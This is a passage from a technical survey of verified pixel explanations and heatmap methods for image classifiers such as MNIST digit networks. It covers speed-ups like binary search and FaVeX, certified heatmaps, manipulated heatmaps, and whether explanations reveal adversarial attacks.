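| Likeliest rival first | 81.4 | 398.9 | 1,312.7 |
| Binary search added | 29.6 | 46.3 | 394.0 |
| New pixel order added | 28.4 | 42.0 | 251.0 |
| QuickXplain instead | 32.2 | 47.4 | 330.1 |

Binary search accounts for almost all of the drop from 439.2 to 42.0 seconds. These averages exclude robust images, for which binary search needs only two checks, so the saving over all images would be larger.

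The new order affects the size of explanations more than the time needed to compute them. It cut traffic-sign explanations from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels, but digit explanations only from 105.7 to 100.8. Wu and colleagues suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible. That can't be true of digit networks in general, because De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban measured 91.3 pixels with the original VeriX order and 72.1 with the VeriX+ order on another small MNIST network, at a budget of 0.1.

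### Explaining a smaller network instead

Each check is also faster on a smaller network. Bassan and colleagues merge hidden units that behave alike within the region into one and add an error range that covers the difference. The smaller network returns a range for each class instead of a number, and this range always contains the original network's output. A guarantee for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

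The reverse does not hold, as their toy network with three inputs shows. The input belongs to class 2, and only some of its three values stay fixed. The table gives the possible scores of the two classes.

| Inputs that stay fixed | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second and third | Three hidden units merged into one | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| Third | Three hidden units merged into one | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
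| Third | Only two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

(Bassan and colleagues simplified the merging step for this illustration.)

With all three units merged, the second input seems necessary. Separating one unit again, a step called refinement, narrows the ranges enough to show that the third input alone is sufficient.

For each pixel, the procedure first attempts the proof on the smaller network. If the proof succeeds, the pixel becomes free. If it fails, the procedure runs the original network on the suspected counterfactual. If the label changes, the pixel must stay fixed. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, so the procedure refines the smaller network and tries again. The final explanation is the same one that testing each pixel on the original network would produce.

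On MNIST this reduced the average time from 207.8 to 122.0 seconds, or 41%. The advantage was larger with a limit of 100 seconds per image, when explanations still had an average of 408.7 pixels with the original network and 204.4 with refinement. Keeping the network at one reduced size worked less well. The best fixed size, 50% of the units, left 285.5 pixels. At 10%, 507.3 remained, probably because the ranges were too wide to prove much. At 90%, where the ranges are tighter but each check takes longer, 372.7 remained.

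### Scaling up to 230,000 ReLUs

FaVeX, the tool by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, saves work by using the similarity between consecutive checks, which often differ by a single pixel. It also changes what happens to pixels that the verifier can't decide.

When a proof succeeds, FaVeX stores the cases into which the verifier split the problem. In the two-unit example there were three: first unit off, both on, and first on with second off. After adding a pixel, FaVeX can start the next check from these cases instead of finding them again. Stored cases can slow the verifier down, so FaVeX discards them when there are too many, or when the previous check ran out of time while FaVeX was testing pixels one by one.

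The restricted attack starts from the image where the last search for a counterfactual ended, which was as close as that search could get to a different label. FaVeX changes only the newly added pixels in that image, starting from 128 points at once. With one new pixel, the attack searches a single dimension instead of several hundred. It can miss counterfactuals that require changing other pixels too, but the verifier can still find those later.

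FaVeX also starts with binary search, and switches permanently to testing one pixel at a time the first time a single pixel fails. By then most of the easy pixels are free, and further batches would mostly fail. The table gives the average time per digit in seconds as each component is added.

| Method | 20 ReLUs, budget 0.1 | 100 ReLUs, budget 0.2 | Three-layer convolutional, budget 0.25 | Seven-layer convolutional, budget 0.25 |
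| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel at a time | 183 | 243 | 1,165 | 7,980 |
| Binary search | 65 | 146 | 1,027 | 9,165 |
| Reuse of cases added | not used | not used | 1,041 | 9,116 |
| Restricted attack added | 26 | 58 | 728 | 5,407 |
| FaVeX, with the switch | 21 | 48 | 613 | 4,447 |

FaVeX was 8.6 times as fast as testing one pixel at a time on the smallest network, but only 1.8 times as fast on the largest. Binary search alone was slower than testing single pixels on the largest network, where explanations contained more than half the image and most batches failed. For digits, most of the gain beyond binary search came from the restricted attack, and reusing cases made almost no difference. A different solver ran the checks on the two small networks without splitting them in this way, and on the large networks a split that helped in one check rarely helped in the next. Reusing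 cases did help on a small traffic-sign network, cutting the time from 477 to 275 seconds.

The speed-ups alone don't make explanations on large networks informative. With a 60-second limit per check, the usual procedure found no counterfactual for any pixel on either convolutional network, so every pixel in the explanation was there because its check was inconclusive. FaVeX therefore lets pixels with inconclusive checks vary during later checks.

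The nine-pixel example with a margin of 1.5 shows why this produces more counterfactuals. Suppose the verifier finds every counterfactual that exists, but can prove the label only while the reach of the free pixels is at most 1.0. Visiting small weights first frees six pixels, with a reach of 1.0. The verifier then can't decide about the pixels with weights 3 and 4, so the usual procedure fixes both and finds a counterfactual only for the pixel with weight 5. If the undecided pixel with weight 3 is instead left free, the reach rises to 1.3, and the pixels with weights 4 and 5 both produce counterfactuals.

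The effect is much larger on real networks. Both procedures in the next table use FaVeX's faster algorithm, at a budget of 0.25.

| Network and treatment of undecided pixels | Explanation | With a counterfactual | Undecided | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three layers, fixed | 248 pixels | 0 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| Three layers, free to vary | 255 pixels | 160 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| Seven layers, fixed | 452 pixels | 0 | 452 | 239 minutes |
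| Seven layers, free to vary | 457 pixels | 207 | 249 | 74 minutes |

Letting undecided pixels vary makes the explanation less than 3% larger and saves most of the computing time. For many pixels that would otherwise be undecided, it also produces a concrete image that the network labels differently. The results for seven layers are averages over only three test digits, and those for three layers are averages over ten. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used 100 digits for each small network.

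One example of this result uses the fifth MNIST test image and the seven-layer network, which has about 230,000 ReLUs. The standard explanation covers a large part of the image and doesn't reveal much. In the new explanation, the counterfactual pixels cover only a small part and mark a change that a person can recognize as turning the digit into another one.

Whether a pixel is labeled counterfactual or undecided depends partly on the order of the checks. In the nine-pixel example, checking the pixel with weight 4 before the second pixel with weight 3 makes the two swap groups. On the seven-layer network, the average number of counterfactual pixels ranged from 123 to 235 across four ways of ordering the checks. An undecided pixel may therefore matter as much as a counterfactual one.

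The experiments also weaken the case for ranking pixels by the lead instead of the predicted digit's logit. The older VeriX+ order gave smaller explanations on three of the four digit networks. On the seven-layer network, explanations averaged 429 pixels with the VeriX+ order, and 457 and 552 with the two versions of the new order. The quality of the bounds may matter more here than whether they are bounds on the lead or on the logit.

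De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban acknowledge that even the networks that take around an hour per image are small compared with many in practical use. At 74 minutes per image, explaining all 10,000 MNIST test digits on one machine would take about 17 months. The seven-layer network was also trained in a way designed to make proofs of robustness easier, so the analysis would probably leave more pixels undecided for a network of the same size with ordinary training.

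### Can a person read hundreds of pixels?

An explanation made up of 457 pixels covers 58% of a digit image. The other 327 pixels can all change by up to 0.25 without affecting the label, which is a strong guarantee. But the explanation does little to show why the network chose a "4", because it includes most of what a person could already see in the image.

The evidence that such explanations are readable is mostly pictures that the researchers judged themselves. For one speed-limit sign, VeriX+ reduced the explanation from 276 to 117 pixels, and Wu and colleagues say the smaller explanation makes more sense because it focuses on the number. They measured size and time, and left the question of whether the explanations are useful to people for future work. For example, a smaller size doesn't show that an explanation lets someone predict the network's next mistake.

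Bassan and Katz argue that explanations may be easier to understand if they consist of units larger than single inputs. They group related inputs into bundles, each of which is either fixed or allowed to vary as a whole. For example, a digit image could be divided into 49 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Testing one block at a time would take 49 checks instead of 784, and the explanation would be a few patches instead of scattered pixels. The guarantee still holds because the verifier checks the same property.

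Bundling pixels into blocks usually fixes more of them than necessary, because one pixel that can't be freed keeps the other 15 in its block fixed. Blocks also hide the detail that matters for a perturbation made of many faint changes. They are suited to showing which part of a digit the network depends on, while single pixels are better for finding its exact weak points.

A counterfactual image is easier to read than a set of pixels when the budget is large enough for the change to look like a stroke, as in the FaVeX example. At a budget of 0.05, the change usually looks like noise, and a person may not recognize anything in it. A program can still use the explanation in that case, by comparing explanation sizes to flag doubtful predictions.

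### Images that no one would write

The budget lets every pixel change independently, so most permitted images are digits with faint random patterns. Real handwriting doesn't vary like that, so a pixel may belong to an explanation only because some pattern that no pen or scanner would produce can change the label.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, discuss explanations that ignore unrealistic inputs. They assume a second classifier, π, that returns 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. Their definition covers inputs made of zeros and ones, with no limit on how many may change. With a budget added, a set A is sufficient if

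π(x′) = 1 implies label(x′) = label(x)

for every image x′ that equals x on all pixels in A and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere. Any set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense also meets this condition, so the smallest explanation can only shrink or stay the same.

An explanation can shrink a lot when it only has to hold for realistic images. In the nine-pixel example, suppose the positive weights add up to 12 and the negative ones to −10, and that real images differ only in overall brightness, so all pixels change by the same amount. A change of up to 0.1 then shifts the score by at most 0.2, far less than the margin of 1.5. The smallest realistic explanation is therefore empty, whereas the ordinary one has two pixels.

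The obstacle is the second classifier, which would have to recognize what all real zeros and ones look like to separate them from everything else. That can be much harder than telling zeros from ones. Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that classifies images of "0" and "1". Finding a minimal explanation for the tree takes a reasonable amount of time, but becomes NP-hard if a neural network decides which images are realistic. More generally, they prove that explaining the realism classifier dominates the complexity of the whole task. For a digit network, the verifier would have to analyze two networks at once, and the second might be larger.

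In a footnote to the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of choosing a budget that keeps all counterfactuals within the range of real data. This seems unlikely to work for digits. Even at a budget of 0.05, the permitted images include faint checkerboards on a black background, which no MNIST digit has. Lowering the budget further makes these patterns harder to see, but eventually every pixel becomes irrelevant and the explanation is empty.

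Restricting explanations to realistic images also excludes most adversarial examples, because an attacker doesn't need to produce plausible handwriting. The ordinary definition is therefore the right one for explaining why a perturbed digit fools the network. The restricted definition is better for finding out how the network tells real 4s from real 9s, but its guarantee is only as reliable as the second classifier, which may itself be a neural network that small changes can fool.

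## Heatmaps and other pixel explanations, and how far to trust them

Most people who want to know why a network read a digit as a "5" use a heatmap, which gives every pixel an importance score and shows the scores as colours. Heatmaps are much faster to compute than verified explanations. In tests by Wu and colleagues, VeriX took about 175 seconds per digit, compared with 13 for Anchors and 9 for LIME, two popular methods without guarantees. In *Don't Lie to Me!* (2023), Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues computed 500 of the simplest heatmaps for MNIST digits in 0.04 seconds.

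### Slopes and contributions

A gradient heatmap shows how steeply the predicted digit's logit zₖ changes with each pixel. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) define it as

importance of pixel j = |∂zₖ/∂xⱼ| / Σ |∂zₖ/∂xᵢ|, summed over all pixels i.

Another common method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value. For a linear score, this product is exactly the pixel's contribution, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*.

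However, a pixel that contributes nothing to a score may still be able to change it. Suppose an image has three pixels, and the lead of "3" over "5" is

s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 5x₃ − 2.1.

The first pixel is white and belongs to a stroke, the second is grey and lies at the stroke's edge, and the third is black background. The lead is 0.4 and the budget is 0.1.

| | Stroke | Edge | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
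| Pixel value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slope of the lead | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Largest drop in the lead within the budget | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input after the full attack | 1.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Gradient times input gives the background pixel a score of zero, although brightening that pixel by 0.1 is enough to change the label. Darkening the other two pixels by 0.1 each doesn't change the label, which still leads by 0.1. The background pixel by itself is therefore the only verified explanation of this label. The gradient heatmap does better, giving that pixel five eighths of the total importance.

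On a real digit, gradient times input colours only the ink, which looks convincing. Fel and colleagues warn about this kind of confirmation bias, since an explanation can make sense to people without describing what happens in the network.

The full attack changes the pixels to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and lowers the lead to −0.4. The gradient heatmap stays the same, because a linear score has the same slopes everywhere. The background pixel appears in the gradient-times-input map, but its score is less than a third of the stroke's, even though it caused most of the drop in the lead. The difference between the gradient-times-input maps before and after the attack (−0.2, −0.1 and −0.5) shows how much each pixel change affected the lead, but computing it requires the original image.

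### Averaging the slope along a path

A slope can also be zero for a pixel that matters. Take the score 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x) for a single pixel x. It rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. For a white pixel the slope is zero, although the score would disappear without the ink. Integrated gradients address this problem, known as saturation, by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline image b to the image x:

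importance of pixel j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

In practice, a program adds up the slopes at a number of points on the path. Ghorbani and colleagues, for example, used 100. With a black baseline, the white pixel in this example correctly gets an importance of 1.

The baseline strongly affects the result. In the three-pixel example, the stroke, edge and background pixels get these scores:

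| Baseline | Stroke | Edge | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| White | 0 | −0.5 | 5 |

Each row correctly divides the difference between the image's lead and that baseline's lead. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in any network because the factor xⱼ − bⱼ is zero, so the heatmap can never show that a network relies on missing ink.

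For an attacked digit, the original image is a more useful baseline. The scores then add up to the change in the logit, or in the lead if we use the lead's slopes, and every pixel the attack didn't change scores zero. In the example, the scores are −0.2, −0.1 and −0.5. They show how much each pixel contributed to the effect of one attack, but not whether another attack could succeed by changing different pixels.

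### Hiding parts of the image

LIME and SHAP only need to run the network, so they also work when its weights are secret. Amich and Eshete (2021) describe both in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*. LIME works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and set randomly chosen parts of each copy to zero.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model g to the network's outputs f, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
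4. Use the coefficients of g as the importance scores.

The fit minimizes Σ π(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))² over the copies x′, where π(x′) is the weight of copy x′. For images, the parts are usually segments of neighbouring pixels. Fel and colleagues point out that 64 segments give more than 10¹⁹ possible copies. LIME can therefore try only a tiny fraction of them.

SHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in a set S have their real values and the others have baseline values. With n features, the importance of feature j is

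φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S without j.

Feature j's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature switches from its baseline value to its real value, taken over all orders in which the features could switch. Suppose the score is the larger of two stroke pixels' values, both pixels are white (1), and the baseline is black (0). Whichever pixel switches first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Blackening one pixel at a time would give both zero, because the other pixel would keep the score at 1.

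Both methods can miss the black background in the same way as gradient times input. Fel and colleagues explain that masking underrates any pixel that already has the mask's value. SHAP avoids part of this problem if its baseline is a sample of other digits, because a black pixel then differs from the baseline wherever those digits have ink.

Anchors returns a set of image segments instead of scores. It searches for a few segments such that the label almost always stays the same when parts of other images replace the rest. This resembles a verified explanation, but it relies on a sample of replacements instead of a proof.

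For a digit before and after an attack, these definitions lead us to expect the following:

| Method | Original digit | Perturbed digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Pixels where a tiny change would affect the digit's logit most | The same for the wrong digit's logit |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Ink only | Ink, with faint scores where the background has brightened |
| LIME, black mask | Segments whose ink supports the label | Segments whose ink or added grey supports the wrong label |
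| SHAP, other digits as baseline | Ink and missing ink that set this digit apart | Mostly the same shapes, scored for the wrong digit |
| Anchors | Segments that usually preserve the label | Segments that usually preserve the wrong label |

None of the right-hand descriptions identifies the image as an attacked one. A naturally misread digit could produce any of them.

### Replacing the background a thousand times

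Wu and colleagues tested how well the segments chosen by Anchors preserve the label. They computed explanations for 100 MNIST digits and 100 traffic signs, then replaced everything outside each explanation with parts of other images from the same dataset. They counted an explanation as robust only if the label stayed the same after every replacement.

| Replacements per image | Robust explanations, digits | Robust explanations, traffic signs |
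| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 85 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| 100 | 52 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| 500 | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

This is a strict test for a method that is only meant to be right almost always. If every explanation preserved the label in 99.9% of replacements, only about 37% of explanations would preserve it in all 1,000, which happens to match the result for digits. But about 99% would preserve it in all of ten replacements, and only 85% did, so some explanations must have failed much more often than once in a thousand replacements.

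The paper lists VeriX as 100% robust in the same table, but that figure applies to much smaller changes. VeriX guarantees that the label won't change as long as background pixels change by at most 0.05, whereas the replacement test used for Anchors could turn a black pixel white. Wu and colleagues didn't run that test on the VeriX explanations, many of which might have failed it.

Explanations of digits averaged 181 pixels with VeriX, 433 with LIME and 495 with Anchors, but these sizes aren't directly comparable either, for the same reason.

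### The same label with a different heatmap

Heatmaps can change greatly between two images that look the same and have the same label. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a 0–255 scale. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for gradient heatmaps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes importance backwards through the network. The network still gave every image the same label, with barely any change in confidence.

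Deliberate changes to the image altered the heatmaps more than random noise did. Ghorbani and colleagues adapted PGD's step-by-step search, using 300 steps to look for the image change that would alter the heatmap most without changing the label. In one photograph of a truck, they shifted the heatmap's most important region to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

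Dombrowski and colleagues could even choose what the new heatmap would show. They searched for a changed image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where h is the heatmap, f is the network's output, and γ sets how much the second term counts. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and in another example the heatmap displayed a sentence announcing that it had been manipulated. The method worked on all six kinds of heatmap they tried, with 100 images for each. No label changed, and the outputs typically differed by about 0.001.

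The two-unit network from the discussion of verifiers shows how this can happen. Its lead is 2.5 − max(0, a₁) − max(0, a₂), where the inputs a₁ and a₂ depend on two pixels that start at 0.5.

| Pixel values | Units that are on | Lead | Slopes for the two pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 and 0.55 | First | 1.9 | −10 and −10 |
| 0.53 and 0.51 | Both | 1.9 | −20 and 0 |

The two images differ by at most 0.04 in any pixel, and the lead is exactly the same in both. But the second pixel has half of the importance in the first image and none in the other, because a ReLU has switched on. In a large network, even tiny changes switch many units.

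Under Ghorbani and colleagues' definition of importance, a heatmap can change only if at least two units respond to different combinations of pixels. A model that applies a single nonlinear step to a weighted sum doesn't meet this condition, although they describe it as the simplest model open to attacks on the heatmap. The single step multiplies all the slopes by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by their sum.

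Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. Images with the same output form a surface, and they show that a heatmap of normalized slopes can change by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it. ReLUs make this surface bend sharply. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve, only while computing the heatmap, limits the bending, and doing so largely restored the original heatmaps. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas the older SmoothGrad method averages the heatmaps of typically 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image.

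Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each gradient heatmap correctly shows the slopes at its own image, but that the network itself changes quickly from one image to the next. It is therefore a mistake to read a heatmap as a description of all similar images. Verified explanations can also differ between similar images, but each one holds across a whole region.

### Certifying the heatmap

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, responded to this instability with a guarantee for each pixel's importance. The procedure works with any heatmap method:

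1. Choose a percentage K, such as 10%.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.15 to the image, 100 times over, and compute a heatmap for each noisy copy.
3. In each heatmap, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
4. Certify a pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it is marked so with a probability above τ = 75%. Certify it as unimportant by the same rule, and otherwise give no verdict.

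The verdict on a certified pixel then stays the same for every image within a straight-line distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 · 0.674 ≈ 0.10,

where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share τ of its area. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and applies to the smoothed map, which combines the noisy heatmaps, rather than to the original one.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a 2019 paper that uses the same technique to certify labels, illustrates the scale with a radius of 1.0, which allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by one grey level moves it by about 1.5, or 15 times the certified radius. The random changes of 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues made move an image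 by more than 100 times that radius, so these certificates don't apply to them.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 heatmap methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. At the input layer, gradient heatmaps, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certifiable pixels. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the effects on the output, while LRP passes the score backwards through the layers and divides it among each unit's inputs. All the methods were more stable when applied to the network's last spatial layer, which gives coarser maps.

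A heatmap can be stable without being informative. Anani and colleagues also arranged four photographs in a square and checked whether the pixels certified as important lay in the photograph of the class being explained. At the last layer, gradient heatmaps had a very high share of certified pixels but did no better than chance on this test, because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. RISE, LRP and a method that slides a mask across the image had nearly perfect results when K was 10%.

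The certificate also doesn't show whether the label is robust. In the three-pixel example, the gradient heatmap is identical for every possible image, yet changing one pixel by 0.1 changes the label. Conversely, a verifier can prove that the two-unit network's label holds for every change up to 0.1, but the heatmap can change completely within that range.

### Importance scores from verified bounds

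EVA, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, uses a verifier to compute a heatmap. It first measures how far a rival digit could overtake the predicted digit k when every pixel may change within the budget:

overlap = highest possible zᵢ − lowest possible zₖ, for the rival i with the largest result.

EVA then fixes a group of pixels, computes the overlap again, and uses the decrease as the group's importance. In the three-pixel example, the lead can fall to −0.4, so the overlap is 0.4. Fixing the black background pixel reduces the overlap to −0.1, so its importance is 0.5. The stroke and edge pixels get 0.2 and 0.1. With exact bounds on a linear score, EVA ranks pixels by how much they can lower the lead, and the black pixel ranks first.

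Fel and colleagues compared EVA with other heatmaps on 500 MNIST digits. The deletion score measures how much of the network's score remains as the most important pixels lose their values, so lower is better. The insertion score does the reverse, so higher is better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds for 500 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times input | 0.222 | 0.611 | 0.04 |
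| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.615 | 1.77 |
| RISE | 0.248 | 0.558 | 2.26 |
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 1.29 |

EVA did much better than the others and took little time, partly because it scored the cells of a 12 by 12 grid instead of single pixels. The quality of the bounds mattered a lot. With interval bounds alone, the deletion score was 0.148.

These scores don't guarantee a correct ranking. Each overlap is a proven upper limit, but the difference between two upper limits isn't a limit on anything, so loose bounds can distort the ranking. If the overlap is zero or less after fixing a group, that does prove the group is enough to keep the label. The digit experiments used a budget of 0.5, so their scores describe large changes rather than faint ones. For ImageNet, EVA estimates part of the bounds by sampling, so the guarantee no longer holds.

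EVA can also focus on one wrong digit and consider brightening and darkening separately. For a "4" with "9" as the target, the map shows where adding or removing part of a line would bring the score for "9" closest to exceeding the score for "4". This is similar to what ViTaX does for a chosen target, but EVA ranks cells, whereas ViTaX gives a set of pixels with a proof.

### Whether a heatmap reveals an attack

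If an attack causes a wrong label by changing certain pixels, we might expect a heatmap for that label to highlight them. Amich and Eshete tested this on a convolutional MNIST network with 99.4% accuracy. They added random noise to the background of each digit but not to its white strokes, which reduced accuracy to 33.1%. The noise was probably much stronger than the budgets used for verified explanations, since faint random noise rarely changes a label.

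Amich and Eshete then computed SHAP scores for the perturbed digits. For one "9" that the network classified as an "8" after the perturbation, most pixels counted in favour of "8", but some of the changed pixels still favoured "9". On average, 49.40% of a perturbed digit's changed pixels favoured the true digit. For each digit, they also averaged the share of changed pixels that favoured wrong digits and the share that counted against the true one. This average was above one half for only 44.31% of the digits.

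They conclude that many successful attacks are only loosely connected to the individual changes. This is unsurprising for this attack, because random noise does not depend on the network's weights. About half of its changes should help the true digit by chance, and 49.40% is very close to half. A PGD attack sets the direction of each change to increase the network's error, so the result could be very different.

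The sign of a SHAP score can also misrepresent a change's effect. In the three-pixel example, the attack darkens the stroke from 1 to 0.9. With a black baseline, the stroke still scores 1.8 in favour of "3", so this measure would count the change as a mistake by the attacker, even though the change reduced the lead of "3" by 0.2. Amich and Eshete's attack largely avoids this problem because it doesn't change the strokes.

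SHAP scores contained some useful information about weak points. When Amich and Eshete added noise only to pixels that had supported the true digit, accuracy fell further, from 33.1% to 24.67%, but 43.4% of the changed pixels still supported the true digit afterwards.

A detector can use explanation scores to find attacks without a person having to recognize them in a picture. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a second network to tell normal images from adversarial ones by their SHAP scores. These scores describe the units in the layer before the output, not the pixels, with one score for each combination of unit and class. The detector reached an AUROC of about 97% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also did well on kinds of attack missing from its training data. On CIFAR-10, a two-dimensional plot of the scores showed ten clusters of normal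 images, one per class, and a separate cluster of adversarial ones.

This is better evidence about hidden units than about heatmaps. If the last layer computes the logits as weighted sums, a unit's SHAP score for a class is its weight times the difference between its activation and the baseline. The detector therefore receives rescaled activations and might work about as well without SHAP. Its warning also doesn't identify any pixels. *ML-LOO* (2019) also bases a detector on importance scores. Attackers who know about such a detector have often defeated it.
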